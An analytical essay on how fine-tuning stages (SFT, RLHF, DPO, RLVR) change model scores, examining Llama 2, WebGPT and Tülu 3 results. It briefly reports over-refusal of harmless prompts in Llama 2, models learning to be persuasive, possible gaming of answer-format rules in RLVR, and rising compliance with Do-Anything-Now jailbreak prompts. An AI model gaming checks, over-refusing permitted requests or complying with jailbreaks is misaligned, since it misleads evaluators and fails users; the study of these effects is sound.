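Touvron and colleagues illustrate their point about careless demonstrations with a chart of reward-model scores for successive versions, starting with SFT models. Over these versions, the lowest-scoring answers disappear and the whole distribution moves upwards. But fine-tuning on the highest-scoring samples should produce that pattern whether or not people agree with the scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already shown that people can disagree with them strongly. They trained a series of summarisation models to achieve higher and higher reward-model scores. People liked the summaries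 better at first and then less, until the scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

The Llama 2 team checked whether its reward scores had diverged from human preferences. The scores matched human ratings collected on a seven-point scale well overall, and a second reward model, trained on public data, showed no divergence either. The upward shift in scores therefore probably reflects better answers. It cannot show that the model surpassed its annotators, because the chart compares versions of the model only with one another.

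A developer can also get rid of the worst answers without reinforcement learning. As Touvron and colleagues argue, SFT trains a model to imitate poor demonstrations, but developers can remove those demonstrations first, and Meta's results improved when it did something similar. Developers can also sample at a low temperature, which makes the model choose its most probable tokens more often. Stiennon and colleagues used the lowest temperature for all their models, including the SFT baselines, because it gave the best summaries. A fair test of whether RLHF removes bad answers should apply both measures to the SFT model.

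The gains were also uneven across skills. Up to V3, Meta trained each version only on samples from the version before. V3 improved overall but was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. The researchers noticed this by reading its poems, and an average reward would not have revealed it. They then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. They report that this dealt with the problem, but they give no figures.

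RLHF also changed how much the model's answers varied. The researchers took 10 creative and 10 factual prompts, sampled 25 answers to each at a range of temperatures, and measured how much the answers overlapped. After RLHF, the model gave much the same answer to a factual question even at high temperatures, while its poems and other creative answers stayed varied. The comparison included the SFT model, so this looks like a real effect of RLHF, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

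The safety evidence comes closer to a proper ablation. Touvron and colleagues compared two intermediate checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts in the RLHF stage and one without. The adversarial prompts raised safety scores and reduced the number of very unsafe answers, with no visible loss in helpfulness. In a related experiment, they kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and varied the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000. As safety data increased, safety scores rose and average helpfulness stayed flat, but the model refused more harmless requests. Such refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 per cent, but were far more common on 210 prompts chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The safety and helpfulness scores again came from Meta's reward models.

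Other improvements in the paper cannot be assigned to SFT or RLHF alone. Between pretraining and the finished chat model, a span that includes both stages, the largest model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 50.2 to 64.1 per cent and its rate of toxic output on ToxiGen fell from 24.6 to 0.01 per cent. The researchers also suggest that the ability to use tools emerged from alignment, since nobody had annotated examples of it. They support this with an example and with scores on arithmetic problems where Llama 2-Chat could call a calculator, but they compare those scores with those of models such as GPT-3 and Toolformer, not with those of their own SFT checkpoint.

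### Whether imitation has a ceiling

To test whether RLHF makes a model's answers better than those of the people who wrote its demonstrations, one would compare the model's answers with human-written ones both before and after RLHF. OpenAI came close to making this comparison before Llama 2.

Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-style models on short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then collected nearly 65,000 human comparisons and trained the models further with PPO against a reward model. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 13-billion-parameter SFT model to the Reddit users' own only 43 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO 61 per cent of the time.

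Some of that preference is due to length, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users, and longer summaries can cover more of the post. After a statistical correction for length, the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model over the human summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65 per cent. Length explained about a third of the gap between that model and the SFT model of the same size. Ratings of separate qualities improved most for coverage of the post's important points, and less for accuracy and coherence. Labelers gave the RLHF model's summaries full marks overall 45 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for SFT and 23 per cent for the Reddit users.

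Reddit users' summaries of their own posts are a fairly weak standard of comparison, however, and the same paper shows how much the standard matters. On news articles, labelers gave an average score of 5.92 out of 7 to summaries from T5, a Google model fine-tuned on human-written highlights without human feedback. The human highlights scored 5.54 at almost the same average length. The first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, though they were about 50% longer. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred those opening sentences to the highlights, and found that 13 of the highlights left out a key point and 10 contained information absent from the article. A supervised model can thus beat its human references without any reinforcement learning, at least when the references are poor.

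This weakens the usual inference that RLHF must be responsible when a model beats human-written answers. If annotators vary in quality, a model that reliably writes a good typical answer will beat many of them. But this doesn't refute Touvron and colleagues, who put the ceiling at the level of the *best* annotators. A fair test of that ceiling would compare the model with the best annotators separately, which an average win rate against all annotators doesn't do.

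The limit on what SFT can achieve also depends on where the demonstrations come from. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers had a model revise its own summaries using only 100 pieces of written human feedback, then selected among the revisions and fine-tuned on the results. Evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human ones 51 ± 5 per cent of the time, compared with 44 ± 5 per cent after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries and 19 ± 3.9 per cent for GPT-3. The final step was ordinary SFT, and the better target answers brought the model level with human writers but not past them.

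*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) offers a comparison with more carefully prepared demonstrations. The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser, collect quotations and write a paragraph-length answer with references. Contractors, most of them graduates, first answered questions using the same browser, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 6,200 of these demonstrations. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons and trained a reward model on them.

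The researchers used the reward model to train the SFT model further with PPO and, separately, to try "best-of-n", which samples n answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one. Unlike Meta's rejection sampling, best-of-n does not change the model's weights. At 175 billion parameters, the PPO model's answers beat the SFT model's 58 per cent of the time. The SFT model with best-of-64 beat the same model with a single sample 68 per cent of the time. Adding PPO to best-of-n helped little.

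Best-of-64 also won 56 per cent of comparisons with the contractors' own answers. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, since they would not expect imitation alone to exceed 50 per cent. They added that an imitating model might still pass 50 per cent by being less erratic than the people it learned from, a reservation that Touvron and colleagues leave out.

Reinforcement learning alone probably didn't beat the human demonstrators here. Converting the win rates to scores with the logistic rule gives estimated win rates against the contractors of about 37 per cent for the plain SFT model and 45 per cent for the PPO model. These are rough guesses, because InstructGPT's results showed that such conversions can be off by several points. They suggest that the advantage over the demonstrators came from choosing among 64 attempts, and that reinforcement learning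 may not have produced it on its own. The 64 attempts also gave the model many more chances to find a useful web page, but required far more computation per answer.

Stiennon and colleagues found a related pattern in summarisation. When PPO and best-of-n reached the same average reward, people judged their summaries to be about equally good. Both results suggest that the improvement comes mainly from favouring outputs the reward model scores highly, and that PPO is one way to build that preference into the language model's weights.

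Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations and reward scores to tune the SFT baseline's sampling temperature and number of passes through the demonstrations. This tuning alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between SFT and reinforcement learning. Without it, they could have reported the original gap as the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

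The rest of Meta's argument depends on judging being easier and more reliable than writing. People agree fairly often when they compare answers. Two labelers chose the same summary about 73 per cent of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' main evaluation, and WebGPT's labelers agreed at the same rate. For Llama 2, agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was lowest when the two models were close in quality. There are no matching figures for how consistently the same people write, so the claim that they vary less as judges is still an impression.

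Llama 2's helpfulness reward model preferred the same answer as annotators 80.7 per cent of the time when they had marked that answer as significantly better. When they had marked the difference as negligible or were unsure, the figure was 54.7 per cent, which is close to chance. Comparisons therefore work well for weeding out bad answers, but they give a much weaker signal for telling a very good answer from a slightly better one, which a model needs in order to surpass the best human writers. Meta's data support the part of the argument about careless answers much better than the part about exceeding the best annotators.

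People who can recognize good work can still be swayed by a persuasive explanation. Huang and colleagues showed crowd-workers 159 tweets that came from a dataset of hateful posts but that ChatGPT had not classified as hateful. On a scale from −1 (not hateful) to 1 (hateful), the average rating was −0.41 when people saw the tweet alone and 0.29 when they also read a human-written note on what the tweet implied. A model trained on people's choices may learn to be persuasive.

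In WebGPT, comparing answers was only somewhat faster than writing them. A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around 10. Comparisons took this long because the contractors had to check claims against the quoted sources. Part of the time saved came from the model supplying these references, so that contractors did not have to research the facts independently. The ratio might be very different for shorter answers to simpler prompts.

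Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair comparison would have spent a similar amount of labeler time on high-quality demonstrations, but they left it out because they considered it too expensive. For WebGPT, we can estimate how much the extra demonstrations would have helped. Contractors spent about 1,550 hours on demonstrations and about 3,600 on comparisons. If they had spent all of this time on demonstrations, the SFT model would have had about 3.3 times as many. Nakano and colleagues found that each doubling of the demonstrations raised the model's reward score by about 0.13, on a scale where a lead of 1 means winning 73 per cent of comparisons. If that trend had continued, an SFT model trained on the larger set would have beaten the original about 56 per cent of the time.

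That is close to the 58 per cent that PPO achieved, and well below the 68 per cent for best-of-64. The trend comes from subsets of the existing demonstrations and might have flattened with more of them. The scores also come from a reward model. Still, the estimate suggests that imitation could have achieved much of PPO's gain in WebGPT with the same human effort, but not the larger gain from choosing among many answers.

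## Reading a benchmark table by stage: preference tuning in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 reports scores on a common set of tests for the checkpoint after each stage, so a reader can measure a stage's effect by subtracting one column from the next. This makes the later stages easier to study than in WebGPT and Llama 2, where a reader has to piece together their effect from scattered win rates and reward scores. The preference stage, DPO, raised the average score at all three model sizes. But much of the rise comes from a single test that uses a language model as judge, and at the largest size that test accounts for nearly all of it.

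The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Tülu 3 in November 2024 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A 405-billion-parameter version followed at the end of January 2025. News coverage, such as AIwire's *Ai2 Launches Tülu3-405B Model, Scales Reinforcement Learning for Open Source AI* (2025), concentrated on comparing the finished model with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, and those comparisons don't show which training stage contributed to the results.

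### How Ai2 built the preference stage

All three models started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models. Ai2 fine-tuned them on demonstrations for about 939,000 prompts, then ran DPO on 271,409 preference pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B. Ai2's *tulu 3 405B*, the post announcing the largest model, describes that model's recipe as very similar, again with a mixture of on-policy and off-policy pairs.

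To make a pair, Lambert and colleagues collected answers to a prompt from several models and asked GPT-4o to rate each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average of the four ratings became the preferred one, and they drew the rejected one at random from the lower-scoring answers. If one answer to the pen prompt got 5, 5, 4 and 4 (an average of 4.5) and another got 4, 3, 5 and 4 (an average of 4.0), the first would be preferred. GPT-4o did not run code or check a sum against a known solution, and it did not rate harmlessness.

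The team used a variant called length-normalised DPO. In ordinary DPO, the logarithm of π / π₀ for an answer is a sum over its tokens, so long answers can move the loss much more than short ones. Suppose training makes every token of an answer 1 per cent more probable. The logarithm of the ratio is then about 0.2 for an answer of 20 tokens and 2 for an answer of 200. The variant divides by the number of tokens, written |y|:

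length-normalised DPO loss = − log σ( (β / |y⁺|) · log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − (β / |y⁻|) · log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Both answers in the example now contribute about 0.01 before multiplying by β. Because the per-token numbers are small, β has to be larger, and Ai2 set it to 5. The per-token version was meant to reduce the bias towards long answers that human and machine judges tend to have, and it beat ordinary DPO in the team's trials.

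### The tests and the scores

The tests cover quite different things, and a point on one is not worth the same as a point on another.

- MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics.
- PopQA asks short factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.
- TruthfulQA, which OpenAI used to grade written answers, is multiple-choice here. The score is the share of probability that the model gives to the true options.
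- DROP asks questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic.
- MATH has competition mathematics problems, and GSM8K has grade-school word problems.
- HumanEval asks for 164 short Python functions. The score is pass@10, so a problem counts as solved if at least one of ten sampled programs passes its tests. HumanEval+ uses the same problems with many more tests.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.
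- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 open-ended requests. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, and the score is a win rate with a statistical correction for length.
- Safety is the average of six tests. Most measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, including ones disguised to get past its training, and one also checks that it answers harmless requests that merely look dangerous.

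In the table, higher is better throughout. Ai2 did not include TruthfulQA or DROP in its 405B results.

| Benchmark | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B RLVR | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B RLVR | 405B SFT | 405B DPO | 405B RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 | – | – | – |
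| DROP | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 74.3 | – | – | – |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
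| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

The published averages also include BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles on which DPO changed the score by about two points or less at every model size. The RLVR columns cover a separate stage with its own training data, so only the change from SFT to DPO measures the effect of preference tuning.

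### How much of the average comes from one test

At 8B, DPO raised the average of twelve tests from 60.6 to 64.7, a gain of 4.1 points. The tests are weighted equally, so the twelve changes add up to about 49 points. AlpacaEval accounts for 21.1 of them. The other eleven tests gained about 28 points in total, an average of about 2.6 each.

The same calculation shows smaller gains outside AlpacaEval for the larger models. At 70B the average rose by 3.6 points, or about 43 in total across twelve tests. AlpacaEval accounted for 23.3 of those points, and the other eleven tests gained about 1.8 on average. At 405B the average covers ten tests and rose from 77.5 to 79.6. The changes add up to 21.7 points, of which AlpacaEval accounted for 19.4, so the other nine tests gained about 0.3 on average. AlpacaEval's share of the total gain rises from 43 per cent at 8B to 54 per cent at 70B and 89 per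 cent at 405B.

AlpacaEval is still useful because it is the only test here that compares whole answers to open-ended requests, which are much of what people use a chat model for. This makes it closer to OpenAI's human comparisons than MATH or MMLU. But a point on AlpacaEval is not equivalent to a point on the other tests. A win rate against a strong fixed opponent can rise by 20 points when a model's style improves, while a 20-point gain on MMLU would be extraordinary.

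Converting the win rates with the reward model's logistic rule makes them more comparable. On that scale, the 8B model gained about 1.3 from DPO, the 70B model 1.0 and the 405B model 0.8. If the conversion held exactly, the DPO models would beat their own SFT checkpoints in about 78, 73 and 69 per cent of comparisons, respectively. These figures are rough, because InstructGPT's results showed how inaccurate such conversions can be and because the win rates are corrected for length. Still, they are in the same range as InstructGPT's 73.4 per cent over its SFT baseline, and they suggest that the benefit shrinks with size even on the test where DPO did best.

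The choice of judge is another reason for caution. GPT-4o chose the training pairs and GPT-4 Turbo judged the test. These two OpenAI models may both favor qualities that users do not, in which case part of the 21 points at 8B measures agreement with OpenAI's models. The correction for length removes only the most obvious of these biases. When Ai2 replaced GPT-4o with other judges for the training pairs, including two sizes of Llama 3.1, the averages after DPO differed by less than a point. The overall gain is therefore unlikely to have depended on GPT-4o in particular, but this comparison doesn't show how much the test result depends on GPT-4 Turbo.

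Including safety tests also changes the average scores used to compare models and stages. Ai2 published the 405B model's average with and without these tests, and its post describes the model's lead over DeepSeek V3 as larger when they are included. But the gain from the preference stage, DPO, is smaller with them, at 2.1 points rather than 2.7 for the 405B model. Comparing stages by their averages therefore requires knowing which tests were included.

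### Whether the gain exceeds the noise

When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT with different random seeds, average scores differed by up to 0.3 points at 8B and 2.6 at 70B. The 8B gain is far larger than that difference, with or without AlpacaEval. At 70B, the full gain of 3.6 points is also larger, but the gain of 1.8 points on the eleven tests other than AlpacaEval is not.

The SFT range is probably too strict a standard, since both checkpoints share one SFT run. The team also kept the best single SFT run at each size, which if anything slightly inflated the baseline. But they chose the preference data by running these same tests on trial models, so the DPO scores also benefited from some selection. Without repeated DPO runs to compare, the 1.8 points at 70B are best read as a likely but modest gain.

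Changes that recur across model sizes are more informative than a single average. AlpacaEval rose by about 20 points in all three models, and MMLU rose by between 2.2 and 4.4 points. TruthfulQA rose by 9.3 and 12.2 points in the two models with results. Safety scores fell at every size. Chance could produce any one of the smaller changes, but it is unlikely to move the same test in the same direction at every size.

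### Which skills improved at 8B

After AlpacaEval, the smallest model's largest gains were on MATH (10.5 points), TruthfulQA (9.3), IFEval (8.3) and GSM8K (8.1). These four scores rose by a total of 36.2 points, while the other seven had a combined loss of about 8.

The rise on MATH is the hardest to dismiss. The test has 5,000 problems, so a gain of 10.5 points means about 525 more correct answers. A program compares each final answer with the known one, so a judge's preferences cannot have inflated the score. The gain is also surprising, because GPT-4o rated the training answers for general quality and nobody verified the solutions. Presumably the SFT model could already solve many of those problems some of the time, and DPO made it do so more reliably. That would fit the formula for the KL-penalised objective, in which the best model is the starting model with its answers reweighted. Sampling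 many answers per problem from the SFT checkpoint would test this explanation, because correct solutions should already appear among them if it is right.

The knowledge tests also suggest that the preference stage changed how the models use what they know. PopQA, which depends almost entirely on recalling facts, did not change at 8B and fell slightly in the larger models. MMLU rose, but it lets the model reason before choosing an option, so a model can improve by working through the question more carefully. If DPO had taught the models many new facts, PopQA should have risen as well.

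The TruthfulQA result repeats OpenAI's from 2022, but without the automatic grader that had exaggerated InstructGPT's gain. The test here only compares the probabilities of fixed options, so a fuller or more cautious style cannot raise the score. The training also targeted truthfulness, since GPT-4o had rated every answer for truthfulness and honesty. But choosing a true statement from a list is easier than writing a long answer without a false one, so we can learn little from the multiple-choice score about the made-up facts that became more common after PPO in InstructGPT.

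The clearest loss was in safety. The fall from 93.1 to 87.2 was much smaller than the 21-point rise on AlpacaEval, but it means that the average failure rate nearly doubled, from 6.9 to 12.8 per cent. At 70B it also nearly doubled, from 5.6 to 11.0 per cent, and at 405B it rose from 12.3 to 14.5. The ratings may be part of the cause. A judge scoring helpfulness and instruction-following will often prefer an answer that does as it was told, and a model that learns to comply more readily may also comply with a disguised harmful request. InstructGPT similarly followed instructions to be offensive more faithfully than the SFT model did. Lambert and colleagues did not test this explanation for Tülu 3. Ai2's model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B DPO* acknowledges that the Tülu 3 models have had "limited safety training" and can produce problematic outputs.

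The loss on programming is much less certain. The HumanEval score fell from 86.2 to 83.9, or about four problems out of 164. A single score on a test that small has a margin of error of around 5 points either way. The HumanEval+ score fell by 2.8 points, but that test uses the same problems, so it is hardly independent confirmation. The larger models show no consistent loss on either test.

Pass@10 may also misrepresent how training changed the model's coding ability. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 20 per cent of its attempts. With ten independent attempts, it has an 89 per cent chance of solving each problem at least once. If training makes the model more consistent, it may then solve one problem in every attempt and the other in none. Its average single-attempt success rises from 20 to 50 per cent, while pass@10 falls from 89 to 50. Preference training often makes a model's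 answers less varied, so a small drop in pass@10 could hide an improvement for a user who asks for one program. The published table has no single-attempt scores to check this against.

### What changes at larger sizes

DPO improved mathematics scores at the two smaller model sizes, but this gain did not carry over to the largest. DPO added 10.5 points on MATH at 8B and 8.6 at 70B, but at 405B the score fell by 3.5, from 63.4 to 59.9. That is about 175 fewer correct answers on 5,000 problems, too many to attribute to the choice of test questions. After DPO, the 405B model scored lower than the 70B model, which reached 62.3.

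Ai2's results do not show why MATH fell. The 405B model's own solutions may already have been better than many of the preferred answers in the data, so training towards those answers made it worse. GPT-4o may also have been unreliable at identifying correct answers to the harder problems, and given high ratings to well-presented ones. The learning rate may have been poorly chosen too, because each trial run at this size is very expensive. The same model's GSM8K score rose by 0.6 points, so the problem did not damage all of its arithmetic. The later RLVR stage, which trained on mathematics with checked answers, brought MATH back up to 67.3.

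DPO raised GSM8K scores at all three model sizes, but the gain shrank from 8.1 points at 8B to 2.4 at 70B and 0.6 at 405B. This is partly because the two larger SFT models already scored above 91, which left less room for improvement. DPO removed 34 per cent of the remaining errors at 8B, 27 per cent at 70B and 9 per cent at 405B. The limited room for improvement therefore explains most of the difference between the 8B and 70B gains, but much less of the drop at 405B.

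Gains on IFEval do not track model size as neatly. DPO added 8.3 points at 8B, 0.5 at 70B and 2.6 at 405B. All three models ended between 81 and 85, although their SFT scores had differed by almost 10 points. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so the 70B gain amounts to three more prompts and could easily be luck. The 8B model seems to have been catching up on a skill that the larger models had already learned from demonstrations. DROP scores rose by 1.2 points at 8B and fell by 3.1 at 70B. The decline resembles, on a small scale, the reading comprehension losses that OpenAI had called an alignment tax.

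At 70B, about all of the gain outside AlpacaEval comes from TruthfulQA and MATH, which rose by a combined 20.8 points. The changes on the other nine tests roughly cancel out. Preference training raised the 70B model's average but did not improve its scores across the board.

### Which data made the stage work

Lambert and colleagues also reran DPO on 8B models with different preference data. These trials show what the stage needed, but most of the differences were small, and the noise measured for SFT may not apply to them.

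Using more distinct prompts raised the average score, but adding more answer pairs for the same prompts did not reliably do so. Prompts not used in SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, so part of what DPO added may come from seeing new requests. But for WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, pairs built on prompts already used in SFT gave a higher average than a mix of used and unused prompts. A model can evidently still learn from a prompt after seeing a demonstration for it.

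On-policy answers also helped. The team had the SFT checkpoint answer the prompts and paired its answers with those of other models, and this mixture beat one made only from other models' answers. A plausible reason is that the DPO loss depends on the margin between two answers. If the model would almost never write either of them, widening the margin may do little to change what it does write. The model is likely to produce its own rejected answers again, so making them less probable has a direct effect.

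To target particular skills, the team then had a language model write prompts based on short descriptions of imaginary people, and built separate sets of pairs for precise instruction following, mathematics and code. The instruction-following pairs raised both the IFEval score and the overall average. The mathematics and code pairs did not improve scores on the tests they were meant for and slightly lowered the average, so Ai2 left them out.

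In a second attempt to improve instruction-following, Tülu 3 added explicit constraints to prompts from the SFT data. One version kept only pairs whose preferred answer satisfied the constraint, which raised IFEval by about a point but slightly lowered the average. The final data combined the pairs from imaginary people with the unverified constraint pairs, as a compromise between IFEval and the other benchmarks. The 8.3-point rise on IFEval at 8B is therefore partly due to data chosen to improve that score, and another preference dataset might not reproduce it.

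Oddly, general preference pairs raised the MATH score by 10.5 points, but pairs about mathematics did not improve mathematical performance. If DPO worked mainly by teaching better solutions, one would expect the opposite.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports later DPO runs that started from the same 8B Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint but used answers from much weaker models. In one run, the preferred answers came from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a model less than half the size of Tülu, and the rejected answers came from a smaller model still. The resulting model's average score was 0.4 points above that of Ai2's official DPO model. That difference is too small to call an improvement, but the weak pairs did about as well as a large mixture with many answers from strong models. In another run, the preferred answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is worse than Tülu at GSM8K, yet Tülu's GSM8K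 score still rose by 5.5 points, about two-thirds of the gain from Ai2's own pairs.

Imitating a weaker solver should not make a model better at arithmetic. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that the model learns from the difference between the two answers, and so can improve beyond the quality of the better one. The result also qualifies Ai2's finding about on-policy answers. Neither answer in the weak pairs came from Tülu, so on-policy data may help within one recipe without being necessary for preference tuning to work.

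*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) suggests the opposite. Its experiments started from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and separately varied the quality of the preferred answer and the gap in quality between the two answers in each pair. The quality of the preferred answer mattered much more than the gap. On this account, DPO works mostly by pulling the model towards good answers, much as SFT does.

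The two findings can both be true because they come from different comparisons. One changes a single property within one dataset, and the other compares two whole recipes, in which a consistent gap between preferred and rejected answers might make up for weaker answers. But they have different implications for Tülu 3. If the gain came from the quality of the preferred answers, more SFT on those answers might have produced much of it. SFT could not have produced a gain that came from the contrast within each pair, because its loss doesn't use rejected answers. The success of weak pairs from the same checkpoint is the more relevant evidence here, and it favors the contrast as the explanation, at least for grade-school arithmetic.

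Other researchers have since begun to compare preference datasets under matched conditions. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) starts with an 8B Llama model that had been through Tülu's SFT, trains it separately on each of five public preference datasets, including Ai2's, and repeats the comparison with a 7B Qwen model. Because the SFT data stays fixed while the preference pairs change, this design separates the effect of the preference data from that of the starting point. Ai2's table of checkpoints cannot separate the two.

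## Testing a targeted stage: verifiable rewards in Tülu 3

DPO trained Tülu 3 on preferences about answers of every kind. In the final stage, RLVR, Lambert and colleagues trained it on three skills that a program can check: grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and following explicit constraints. They evaluated the 8B and 70B models on one benchmark for each skill (GSM8K, MATH and IFEval) and nine benchmarks for other things, which serve as a rough control. At 8B, the three targeted scores rose, while the total of the other nine fell slightly.

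### How the stage ran

The training data contained 29,946 prompts: 7,473 training problems from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with constraints. The team made the instructions by taking requests from an earlier Tülu dataset and adding constraints of the types IFEval uses, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. Each type has its own checking program. The team put worked examples before each mathematics problem, as in the tests, and used the tests' rules for finding the final answer. The training problems differed from the test problems, but they came from the same sources and were marked the same way.

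The pen prompt ("Pens cost £2 for three. What do twelve pens cost?") resembles an easy GSM8K problem, and the stored answer would be 8. Suppose the model samples one answer that ends "four lots of three at £2 make £8" and another that reasons that twelve pens at £2 each cost £24. The program checks the last number in each answer and gives the first a reward of 10 and the second 0. A third answer, "They cost £8 for all 12", also gets 0, because its last number is 12. The model can therefore also learn from this reward to put the result at the end. An answer that reaches the length limit without finishing gets a penalty of 10.

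PPO then compares each reward with a prediction from a second network, the value model. If the value model predicts 6 for this prompt, the correct answer scored 4 above the prediction and the wrong one 6 below. After rescaling these differences across the batch, PPO makes the tokens of the correct answer more probable and those of the wrong one less probable. The language model learns mostly from problems that it gets right some of the time. Once it solves a problem nearly every time, the value model predicts nearly 10, and another correct answer changes little. If it never solves a problem, every answer gets the predicted reward of 0, and it learns nothing.

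The KL penalty is small next to a reward of 10. The final 8B run used β = 0.05, so an answer that has become eight times as probable as it was under the DPO checkpoint loses only about 0.1 points. In the exact solution to the objective, π is proportional to π₀ · exp(r / β), which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(10 / 0.05), or about 10⁸⁷. That model would solve practically every training problem that the starting model had any realistic chance of solving, and it would keep the starting model's relative probabilities among correct answers. Real runs stop long before that point, so the learning rate, the length of the run and the choice of checkpoint also determine how far the model moves.

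### From the DPO checkpoint to the RLVR checkpoint

The 8B model's scores rose on all three targeted tests, from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval. Its scores on the other nine tests fell by 1.5 points in total, so the average across all twelve rose by only 0.4, from 64.7 to 65.1. That rise is barely larger than the 0.3-point range the team had found between SFT runs with different seeds, so the individual tests are more informative than the average.

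The GSM8K gain is the most convincing of the three. It amounts to about 44 more correct answers out of 1,319, and the team picked the 8B checkpoint by its scores on MATH and IFEval, so those two scores are more likely to be inflated. The IFEval gain is only about seven prompts and could be due to chance. Some 8B runs scored higher, reaching 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, but they tended to do worse on other tests.

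Better formatting could account for part of the MATH gain. During development, Lambert and colleagues found that a more flexible rule for locating the final answer could raise MATH scores by up to 10 points, because models often ignored the expected format. They used the flexible rule in both the test and the reward, so a model might still gain a little by putting its answer where the rule can find it.

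At 8B, RLVR raised the score on DeepMind Mathematics, a test the team held back during development, from 33.0 to 35.4, a larger gain than on MATH. DPO had added 10.5 points on MATH but only 0.7 on DeepMind Mathematics. These results suggest that the RLVR gain was not confined to MATH, although answers written in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, sometimes interfered with marking on DeepMind Mathematics too. There is less evidence that RLVR improved constraint-following in general, since the score on IFEval-OOD, which uses constraint types absent from IFEval, rose by only 0.4 points.

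The 8B model's largest loss was in safety, from 87.2 to 85.5, and most of it came from Do-Anything-Now, one of the six safety tests. This test has 300 harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get past a model's safety training. The model refused 69.7 per cent of them after DPO and 62.0 per cent after RLVR, so it complied with about 23 more after RLVR. Scores on HarmBench, which contains more direct harmful requests, hardly changed. The checking programs in RLVR don't test whether an answer is safe, so the reward did nothing to preserve refusals. It may have discouraged them, since a one-line refusal fails an instruction to write three paragraphs.

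At 70B, the average score stayed at 76.2. MATH rose by 0.7 points and IFEval by 0.6, while GSM8K stayed at 93.5, which the team considered close to its ceiling. The run took 2,880 GPU-hours but barely changed the model. KL divergence from the DPO checkpoint remained well below 1, probably because the learning rate was low. The team had chosen that rate after a higher one made the divergence rise sharply and average scores drop. With so little change to the model, the run doesn't show whether RLVR could do more at this size.

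The 405B run trained only on the MATH training problems. The team dropped the GSM8K problems because the model already did so well on them, and the constraints because they had helped little in early runs. The team still used PPO, with a value model of only 8 billion parameters to save compute. The MATH score rose by more than 5 points within 25 steps, and from 59.9 to 67.3 after 75 steps.

Of this 7.4-point gain, 3.5 points recovered what DPO had lost from the SFT checkpoint's score of 63.4, and the other 3.9 went beyond that score. Checkpoint selection is less of a concern than at 8B, because the team used the last checkpoint saved before they ran out of compute, when MATH was still improving. The other nine tests gained 3.1 points in total, and the average rose from 79.6 to 80.7.

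With 1,856 answers per step, the first 25 steps used only about six answers for each training problem. A rise of more than 5 points from so little training suggests that the model could already solve many of these problems. DPO may have made it solve them less reliably, or present its answers in a form that the marking rule missed. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

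### What made the stage work

Before the final runs, Lambert and colleagues tried RLVR on one task at a time, starting from a development DPO checkpoint and using four values of β between 0.1 and 0.01. On each task, they obtained models that beat the starting checkpoint on the matching test, but the average score across all tests did not always rise. In the two mathematics tasks, letting the model drift further from the starting checkpoint did not reliably increase the reward.

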